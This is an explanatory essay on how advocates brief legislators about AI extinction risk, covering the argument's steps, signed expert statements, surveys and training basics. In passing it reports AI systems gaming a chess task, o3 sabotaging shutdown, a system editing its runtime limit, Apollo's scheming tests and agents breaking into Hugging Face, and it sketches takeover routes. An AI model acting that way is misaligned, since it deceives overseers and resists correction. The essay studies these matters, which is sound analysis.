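# How AI Extinction Risk Is Explained to Policymakers

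## What argument is being simplified, and for whom?

Some researchers, campaigners and AI developers believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. In recent years they have taken this belief to legislators, who have little time and rarely a technical background, so they have reduced a long argument to a few short claims. Most of this happens in private meetings that go unreported, though the press sometimes waits outside prominent ones.

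On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, hosted a private briefing on AI dangers at the US Capitol for members of both houses. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, spoke. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, had announced two other speakers, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software platform Hugging Face. Nobody kept minutes or took sworn testimony, according to HuffPost Greece (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, so the public has only what participants told reporters afterwards. When reporters asked Hinton how long Congress had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*. He said that AI was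 now designing better AI and would get out of control unless somebody slowed it down.

The Korean broadcaster SBS (2026), in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"*, relayed two more reactions reported by NBC News. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, thought that legislators were in the last few minutes in which they could gain any meaningful control over agents that had begun to copy themselves. John Kennedy, the only Republican who came, said that humanity could be in danger if AI became an independent species superior to humans, and that even a 1% chance of this should be taken seriously. These are the conclusions of several lines of reasoning, and a newcomer could not work out from any of the three remarks why a more capable machine would harm anyone.

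*Framing* means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress, so that a listener sees its causes, stakes and remedies in a particular way. Sanders has used at least two frames for AI. According to SBS, he has warned for years that it will destroy millions of jobs, harm young people who rely on it too much and concentrate power in a few hands. At a livestreamed panel in April 2026, he said that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*). The technology and its owners are the same in both frames, but in the first the harm falls mainly on workers and children. In the second it falls on everybody, and the obvious remedy is to slow or stop AI development.

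An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In conversation, people often shorten this to "extinction", which leaves out the second half. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and *loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alignment can fail without loss of control. For example, if a chatbot flatters its users against its developer's wishes, the developer can retrain it. The extinction argument requires both a misaligned system and the failure of every later attempt to correct it.

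### The argument at full length

Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, wrote one of the more careful long versions: Fenwick and Qureshi (2025), in *Risks From power-seeking AI Systems*. They divide the case into five claims, of which the last two concern human conduct (people might build dangerous systems without enough safeguards, and work on the problem is worthwhile). The part of the argument that concerns the machines themselves also comes to five steps:

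1. Companies will build highly capable AI agents, that is, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human instruction along the way.
2. Some of those agents will have goals that nobody intended.
3. Most goals give an agent reasons to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.
4. Agents more capable than people could succeed in this against human opposition.
5. The result could be permanent.

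The case for the first step is mostly commercial. A system that can finish a job of several weeks is worth far more than one that can manage ten minutes, and long jobs require making and revising plans. Fenwick and Qureshi expect companies to add what they call situational awareness, meaning that the system understands itself and its surroundings well enough to get round obstacles, since otherwise a person has to stand by and help. People dispute how soon such systems will arrive, and whether "goal" is the right word for what directs them. On the second question, Fenwick and Qureshi argue that it makes sense to say a self-driving car has the goal of reaching its destination, as long as saying so helps us predict what it will do. Existing systems meet that modest standard. But the car's goal ends when it arrives, and the later steps need a goal that persists from one situation to the next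 and reaches far into the future.

The evidence for the second step is a collection of training failures of two kinds. In specification gaming, a system follows an instruction literally but defeats its purpose. Researchers asked some reasoning models to win at chess, and the models hacked the game program so that it declared checkmate. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fitted its training but fails in new situations. One system learned a simple racing game in which a coin always lay along the route. When the coin appeared off the shortest route, the system kept veering towards it and sometimes lost the race.

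Fenwick and Qureshi concede that these problems may be temporary, since developers may get better at instilling the right goals. But they argue that a very capable system could work out that behaving as its developers wish is the best way to achieve its actual goals, so good behaviour in testing would stop being evidence of good goals. This argument is strong but awkward, because it discounts in advance much of the evidence that could count against it. To settle the matter, researchers would have to go beyond ordinary test results and examine a model's internal workings or what it does when nothing suggests that anyone is watching.

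The third step, *instrumental convergence*, is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. A driver needs fuel whichever city they want to reach. Similarly, the argument goes, a system can more easily reach almost any long-term goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal unchanged and has more money and computing power. Fenwick and Qureshi cite some early signs, though they call these incidents relatively minor. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even when explicitly told to allow them. Another system, meant for scientific research, tried to edit the code that limited its running time.

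The dispute is over whether a system with a reason to gather resources would also have a reason to disempower humanity. Fenwick and Qureshi connect the two by supposing that the system expects people to reprogram it or switch it off, and so comes to treat them as an obstacle. The system might bargain instead, but they answer that a sufficiently capable system might gain little from bargaining, just as humans do not negotiate with wild animals before clearing a habitat. The argument then depends heavily on the nature of the system's unintended goal. A system whose goal expires within hours, or which also has a strong aversion to causing harm, has much weaker reasons to fight for its own survival.

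Fenwick and Qureshi offer three routes in support of the fourth step: a single superintelligence, collusion among different advanced systems, and an army of copies. They work through the last. Once a system can do roughly human-level work, companies have a strong incentive to run hundreds of millions of copies, which earn money, do research and find ways to run still more copies on the same hardware. If the original concealed an unintended goal, all the copies share it. The usual phrase "smarter than us" obscures the fact that this route does not require any single machine to be cleverer than a clever person. Sceptics doubt that such a workforce could get far without hands, because factories, power stations and laboratories are slow and people own them. Fenwick and Qureshi accept that the physical world may be a bottleneck but think a great deal of progress is possible without it.

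The fifth step, that the outcome would be permanent, needs little argument if everyone is dead. If people survive but lose power, it again depends on step three, because a system with reasons to protect its position would keep doing so, and it does not age or leave office. People can dispute whether the loss of control would be so complete. It could be limited to one company or country, and the rest of the world might then recover.

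Because the steps form a chain, the probability of the conclusion is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where p₁ is the chance of the first step and each later p is the chance of a step given the ones before it. Giving every step 90% makes the conclusion 59% likely, while 70% a step makes it 17% likely and 50% makes it 3% likely. So two people can each find every step believable and still differ nearly twentyfold about the conclusion. Broadband Breakfast reported that Hinton has put the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, while Tegmark thought the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI "likely to be a lot higher than 20%".

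Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can mislead, however, in ways that a legislator with half an hour will not hear about. Dividing the argument into more steps makes its conclusion look less likely, and a step can come true in more than one way. If ten systems each had a one-in-ten chance of acquiring a dangerous goal, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Systems that companies train by similar methods are not independent, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 10% and 65%, and nobody knows where.

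### Who explains it, and who listens

Several organisations do much of the explaining, and their requests differ. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, published the 2023 statement on extinction risk that most briefings begin with. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, was working on alignment long before today's chatbots existed, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, organises open letters, including one in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development and a later one opposing the building of superintelligence. PauseAI, made up largely of volunteers, lobbies and protests for a halt to the training of the most powerful models.

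ControlAI does the most systematic work inside parliaments. A forum analysis, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, describes its plan to directly inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, officials and journalists, and to ask each for a public stance. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, claims in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* that its efforts led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, at which people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute also testified. In the United States, ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and it asks for a global prohibition on developing superintelligence.

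*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online dialogue between Akash Wasil and hath, describes the 50 to 70 meetings Wasil held with congressional staffers in May and June 2023, while he was working on policy at the Center for AI Safety. He got the meetings by sending a short mass email to technology staffers, and mostly met legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who are mid-level and junior staff. He had expected talk of extinction to sound like science fiction to them, but most had no settled view, and many were glad to find someone who would tell them what a large language model is. In about one office in ten, staff told him that their member was thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. More often, staff were worried but did not intend to act, and said they were glad that somebody else was working on the problem.

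Wasil warns that staffers have to be kind to visitors, and he put more weight on the minority who sent him drafts or introduced him to colleagues. By his count, about four of the people he met both cared a great deal about extinction risk and were in a position to help with legislation. A commenter under the dialogue, who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018, wrote that power in Congress lies with committee chairs and a small share of members, and that the offices easiest to get into employ people to make visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees are important.

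In Britain the briefers more often met the members themselves. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI briefed over 70 parliamentarians from the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She judged that 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, meaning they had occasionally used something like ChatGPT, perhaps for help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The meetings lasted about 45 minutes.

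García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) that she had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person. She had expected the parties to differ but found that other things mattered more, such as a background in computer science or a child with a job in technology. Her percentages are her own judgements of people who had agreed to see her, and those who refused were presumably less curious. Still, although she and Wasil worked in different countries and years, both found listeners who knew little, asked basic questions and had almost no time.

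### A briefing from start to finish

García Martínez keeps about 80% of her pitch constant and experiments with the rest. She insists on giving the expert warning first and on explaining how AI works before discussing scheming.

García Martínez begins by quoting the 2023 statement and putting the list of signatories on the table. If she simply said that AI poses an extinction risk, the listener would ask how, and she would have to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. Parliamentarians scan the list for names they know ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates"). Some are uneasy that the people building the technology signed it, and she tells them that she felt the same and asked herself what was driving the concern. That question leads into the rest of the meeting. The statement is a single sentence and contains no reasons, so a person could have signed it because they accepted the five steps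 or because of a different fear, such as AI-designed germs.

The next point is how companies make AI, summed up in the slogan "AI is grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas a neural network learns its abilities from patterns in large amounts of data, and its developers cannot tell how it works just by inspecting the result. This prepares the listener for step two but does not establish it, because not understanding a system is a reason to worry about what goals it might have acquired but does not show that it has acquired a bad one.

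Then the briefer explains that companies are building agents as well as tools. García Martínez offers a quotation from Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, who warned in Munich in 2025 of risks from systems that act autonomously "with only limited human instruction". The listener now has step one and may well take step three as given. The least obvious part of the argument is why an agent with a harmless-sounding task would resist being switched off, and no slogan on her list covers it.

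As an example of bad behaviour, García Martínez uses an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, along with its two-minute video and a *Times* article with a headline about ChatGPT trying to stop its own shutdown. When she brings out press cuttings, members often ask to keep them. She also explains that a system doesn't have to be conscious or evil to scheme. It only has to infer correctly that its developer's intended strategy is not the one that best serves its own long-term goals. A short video cannot easily convey how the tests were set up. Apollo's researchers wrote the goal and the conflict into the tests because they wanted to know whether models were capable of scheming at all, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

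Finally, advocates make a request. In Britain, García Martínez asked parliamentarians to sign a three-paragraph statement that repeated the expert warning, praised specialised AI for science and medicine, asserted that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and called on the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. With members who came to know the subject better, she went on to discuss a prohibition. She learned to mention the request early after one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Wasil met the same impatience in Washington, where staffers kept asking whether he had draft legislation. He had none and wished he did.

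This sequence leaves out steps four and five, which explain how machines might defeat human opposition and why the defeat would last. Only the word "extinction" in the opening statement implies them. The omission hardly matters for some requests. A legislator who doubts step four can still think that companies should have to test their most powerful models. But the case for banning superintelligence depends much more on the missing steps.

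American volunteers have a more condensed version of the argument. Alon Torres used material from ControlAI and PauseAI to make two downloadable documents (Torres, 2026): *AI Safety Briefing*, a handout for legislators, and *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, for the visitor's own use. The sheet divides a half-hour meeting into two minutes of thanks, five on who is concerned, seven on key concepts, eight on solutions, and eight on questions and the request, so the whole explanation of AI has to fit into the seven minutes on key concepts.

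### The rules, and what repetition does

The advocates' simplest rule is to avoid jargon. García Martínez lists "AGI", "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" as words that lose people. Another rule is to start from something the listener already accepts. She takes this from Yudkowsky, who observed that people whose explanations fail have usually taken one step back when they needed to take two or more. So she asks questions when a member resists. One member told her that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". An answer about neural networks would have been useless to him, and she suggests asking instead whether boards always prevent harm.

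She also wants arguments that the listener can repeat. A member who backs a campaign will have to defend it to constituents and colleagues in his own words, so a dense case that he soon forgets is no use, even if it persuades him at first. She later said the rule was also about honesty, because nobody can safely pass on the arguments of a briefer who tells Conservatives one thing and Labour another. She therefore kept the word "extinction" in the campaign statement, although the first staffers and MPs to see it told her that nobody would sign. Wasil believed the same underlying argument but framed it differently in 2023. He included loss of control in a longer list of dangers and rarely dwelt on it, and later thought that he should have stressed it more.

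Arguments lose accuracy as they are repeated, though, and the advocates' own documents show this. García Martínez quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said on a podcast, "Maybe we now like understand 3% of how they work." In the *Meeting Cheat Sheet* this has become "Creators understand ~3%", which presents an offhand guess as a measurement. Her 140 British briefings have become "congressional" ones. If a legislator objects that experts disagree, the volunteer can reply that they disagree only about how great the risk is and how soon it will come, not about whether it exists, and that "Even the floor is 10%." Torres gives no source for that floor, and some eminent AI researchers reject the extinction argument outright, so a legislator who repeats the line in committee can expect a colleague to name one of them.

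## Why do briefings open with what experts have signed?

A briefer who says that AI poses an extinction risk has to give reasons for the claim. If she says that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a warning about extinction, she only has to show the list of signatories. The listener can still reject the warning, but he then has to explain why those people would be mistaken or insincere. García Martínez strengthens the effect by pointing out the company heads (Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis) and explaining who Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. Bengio is a computer scientist in Montreal who, like Hinton, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

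Citing a statement that experts have signed is an appeal to authority, which legislators rely on in most technical subjects. It supports the briefer's claims only as far as they match what the experts signed. It is also weaker if the signatories are unrepresentative of their field or have something to gain.

### What the signatories asked for

The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories included executives from Microsoft and Google but none from Meta, according to the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction*. García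 Martínez's suggested script credits the warning to "Nobel Prize winners", but Hinton, whom she names, won his prize only in 2024.

The organisers wanted a short text that would make it easier for people to voice a worry they already had and to see how many others shared it. They managed this by asking very little of signatories, who did not have to commit to a law or a slowdown. The head of an AI company could sign it and go on training models.

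The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that companies will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the project. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at launch. The total later passed 50,000, but anyone can sign, so it is evidence of public support more than of expert opinion.

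Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. He names nobody who runs a leading AI company. The signatories described the demand differently. Russell said it was only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". Tegmark said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence and that 95% of Americans did not want a race to build it. The institute's poll had found that 5% supported the existing, unregulated development of AI. That result doesn't support Tegmark's 95% figure, because a person can want some regulation and still want to win a race.

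*Pacing the Frontier* was published on 28 July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its signatories all work for AI companies. They write that these companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the statement had more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so.

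CNN misreported this request almost at once. Its story, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), said the signatories were urging the government to slow AI development, when they had asked for the means to slow it later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some of them doubted that slowing down would work at all. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than a panic. Members like to keep press cuttings, so a briefer who gives them the CNN story leaves them with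 an inaccurate record of what these employees asked for.

Vague wording helped the letter attract signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the phrase "emerging risks" would make readers think of the recent hacking, while many signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes the complaint and partly agrees, but thinks the organisers got about as much clarity as they could without losing signatures. He also cites a rough count by Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, with senior people well represented.

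The request in these three texts changed from attention in 2023 to a prohibition in 2025 and preparations for a possible slowdown in 2026. The signatories changed too. Hinton and Bengio signed both the 2023 statement and the call for a prohibition, so a briefer can fairly cite them for either. From the 2023 statement, a briefer can cite Altman, Amodei and Hassabis only as acknowledging an extinction risk. ControlAI opens its briefings with their names and asks for a global prohibition, so a listener could easily assume that the company heads want one too.

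### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

For loss of control, briefers can cite a more cautious authority than any of these statements, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park asked for a regular review of the evidence, and this second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The senior advisers included Hinton, Russell and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is well known for doubting predictions of imminent superintelligence. The report makes no policy recommendations.

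Bengio and colleagues define loss-of-control scenarios as those in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". A listener may not expect this definition to include cases where people eventually regain control, or to exclude a system that ignores an instruction and is then switched off. Even if control is never regained, humanity might be permanently marginalized rather than driven extinct, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which uses the definition to plan emergency responses.

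According to the Report, such a scenario becomes possible if systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Inside Privacy's summary for lawyers, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, notes that experts' views of the likelihood vary widely. AI Governance Tracker's unofficial summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that existing systems lack the capabilities for full loss of control but are improving in the relevant areas. Bengio and colleagues also found that testing had become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. They wrote five months before the Hugging Face break-in, so a briefer who cites them in late 2026 should give the Report's date.

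### What the rest of the field thinks

A list of signatories doesn't show what share of experts agree. The 2023 list shows that several hundred informed people took the risk seriously, but nobody knows how many others read the sentence and declined to sign. Researchers use surveys to try to estimate that share.

In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%. When they asked another group about the same outcome as a result of human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the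 broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the reversal suggests that a few words in a question can change the answers about as much as a real difference of opinion would.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or higher. A briefer can quote this remarkable proportion without exaggeration. But on the broader question, half the field gave 5% or less, so the 10% "floor" that Torres offers to volunteers is twice the median.

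Severin Field wanted to know why researchers disagree so much about AI risk. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Of his 111 respondents, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded him. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements rather than to estimate a probability.

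| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

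AGI (artificial general intelligence) here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field found that 77% thought researchers should worry about catastrophe and 43% thought others worry too much. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people evidently held both views. A campaigner could quote the 77% and a sceptic the 43%, and both would be quoting Field accurately.

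Field found that respondents fell into two groups. One sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to believe that people can switch it off, that it will have no goals of its own and that fears about it are overblown. The other sees AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The first group was less familiar with the vocabulary of AI safety, and 63% of all respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind step three of the extinction argument, or had only heard of it. Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments.

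The evidence for Field's explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly gave respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Their opinions hardly moved, whichever they read. A reading of under five minutes is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the result doesn't refute his explanation, but it does suggest that experts who have made up their minds are harder to persuade than legislators who haven't.

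### The researchers who reject the argument

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the 2023 statement came out, has put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1%, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put it at 99%. Much of LeCun's confidence comes from his view of the technology. In a 2023 paper, he and Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on language alone will never approach human intelligence, and in 2024 he said that general intelligence would take years, maybe decades. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) collects several arguments of this kind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks current methods need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, is said to have compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

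Other researchers share LeCun's and Marcus's doubts about the method. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported in March 2025 that 76% of the 475 researchers it surveyed thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. But the question was about how to build such a system, and someone who doubts this route could still fear whatever replaces it.

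The Brookings article also shows how quickly arguments about timing go out of date. In July 2025 its author saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. Nolan reports that by June 2026 Anthropic was claiming that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code merged into its own codebase. Writing code is only part of research, and the figure comes from the company itself, but the 2025 statement would now need a good deal of qualification.

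The author also argues that AI models are tools that do only what people tell them to do, a point that doesn't depend on timing. Yet he accepts that a very capable tool with a badly specified task could fight people who tried to stop it, and he concludes that building superintelligence before solving alignment would be extremely risky, though he thinks there is plenty of time. He disagrees with the 2023 signatories about far less than LeCun does, so a briefer who faces a sceptical legislator would do well to find out which sceptic the legislator has been reading.

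### Do company heads exaggerate the danger?

Some legislators suspect that the company heads are advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, and that appeals to investors. Journalists raised this suspicion the day the 2023 statement came out. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ended with the question of whether it was a marketing ploy. A related worry is that the companies want rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

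García Martínez calls the objection fair but offers two answers. The scientists Bengio and Hinton give the same warning, and Hinton left Google to speak freely. Employees have also given it against their own interests, some of them ready to give up millions of dollars in equity. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter, six of them anonymously. According to The Hill, they complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies at fault. The letter is unlikely to be marketing, because the signatories were criticizing the companies.

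These answers deal well with the charge of insincerity. They do less to show that the warnings are correct, since people can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. There is also a selection effect, because an employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to resign over it, and no newspaper would report it if he did. The company heads' own signatures are the weakest evidence, because they gave up nothing by signing the 2023 sentence. Amodei's signature on the 2026 letter is slightly stronger evidence, as he was asking for mechanisms that could one day slow his own company. But they would slow his competitors too, and a company near the front might be content with that.

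Suspicion about financial motives applies to sceptics of the risk too. Meta's executives stayed off the 2023 list of signatories while its chief AI scientist dismissed the risk, and Meta donates to Brookings, as the Brookings article discloses. Neither fact shows that the sceptics are wrong. A financial interest on either side is a reason to look for people without one, and there are such people on both sides.

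### What a quoted probability means

Shortly before the Senate briefing in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reported that Bernie Sanders responded by calling on senators to meet. Researchers call this kind of estimate a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom".

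Hubinger was describing how strongly he believes something. If a weather forecaster often gives a 10% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way, because there are no past cases to count and no one would be left to check afterward. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, called his own revised probabilities for how the world will handle AI "just my guesses". He still thinks it's worthwhile to write numbers down, because people can then check that they are consistent with each other and change them as evidence comes in.

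People who repeat these figures often leave out the event, time period and assumptions behind them. Hubinger's figure is for everyone dying within ten years. At exactly 10% a decade, the risk would reach 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, over fifty years. Someone who means 10% over a whole century, spread evenly, is giving only about 1% for the next decade. Other estimates include permanent disempowerment, as Grace and her colleagues did, or assume that superintelligence has already arrived, which makes the number larger. Two experts who both say "10%" may therefore disagree by a factor of ten, and quite different numbers may reflect the same view.

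Averaging the numbers doesn't help much either. Soares describes the experts as divided between those who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and those who put it above 90%, so a figure midway between the two camps would match neither view. A legislator can reasonably conclude from the numbers that many informed people don't regard the danger as negligible. For some purposes that is enough, as it was for John Kennedy after the Senate briefing, but it helps much less in deciding how burdensome a precaution to accept. To decide that, a legislator will learn more by asking experts what outcome they have in mind, and by when, than by asking whether the true figure is 8% or 15%.

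## Are AI systems grown rather than built?

A briefer who shows policymakers a list of names still has to explain what the people on it are worried about. García Martínez begins with how companies make AI systems, which she sums up as "AI is grown, not built". People who want very different laws use versions of this phrase, including the head of Anthropic and the campaigners who want to ban companies like his from building superintelligence.

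### Where the phrase comes from

García Martínez credits the slogan to *The Compendium* (2024), in which Leahy, Alfour and colleagues tried to collect the main arguments about extinction risk in one place for readers who know nothing about AI. One of those colleagues was Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and ControlAI's briefers unsurprisingly adopted the phrase. Connor Leahy, who runs an alignment company called Conjecture, had already described neural networks as "more like they're grown" in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). When he discussed the new document on another podcast, Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), the segment on this point was titled "AI is grown, not written".

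The second chapter of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". On the chapter's accompanying web page, *Resources for Chapter 2*, they concede that AIs are code running on computers but argue that these systems break many assumptions people make about human inventions.

The industry's version of the claim is milder. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei wrote that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of research into the inner workings of neural networks, is fond of saying that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built". Amodei used nearly the same words at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying "we grow them more than we build them", and compared the process to the development of a child's brain.

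The phrase "more than" allows for some building, which the campaigners' "not" rules out. "Written" is the most accurate of their three verbs, because companies don't write down the rules by which an AI model works. They do build things to make one, including data centres and huge collections of text, and they carefully craft some of its behaviour.

### How training works

A model consists mainly of *weights*, numbers learned in training and stored in files that can be copied. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with the weights many times to produce an output. Engineers write the program that does this arithmetic, which is ordinary software and short compared with a word processor. The model's abilities depend on the weights, which nobody writes. They start as random numbers, and training changes them.

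A language model's training begins with text. The computer shows the model a passage with the next word (or piece of a word) missing, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece. The lower the probability it gave the real one, the larger the error. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error, and moves it a little in that direction. The computer repeats this for an enormous number of passages.

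A model with a single weight, w, illustrates the procedure. Suppose that it multiplies its input, x, by w, and that the training data consist of one example, in which x is 2 and the correct output, y, is 6. The weight starts at 1, so the model outputs 2, which is 4 too low, and the squared error is 16. The procedure then calculates the slope of the squared error, meaning how fast the error changes as w changes. The slope is 2x(wx − y), or 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. Because the slope is negative, raising w will reduce the error. The procedure multiplies the slope by a step size, set by the developer at 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight, giving 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. It then repeats these steps starting from 2.6.

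| Corrections made | Weight | Answer when x = 2 | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.026 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001 | −0.128 |

Each correction removes four-fifths of the remaining distance, so repeated corrections bring the weight as close to 3 as anyone likes, even though nobody typed in that number. This is what people mean when they say that a model learned something its developers did not program.

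The developer chose everything that determined the final weight, including the example that paired 2 with 6 and the step size of 0.1, although she didn't choose the weight itself. If she had paired 2 with 10, the weight would have approached 5. If she had set the step size at 0.25, the weight would have jumped from 1 to 5 and back again forever, and with a larger step each jump would have been wider than the last.

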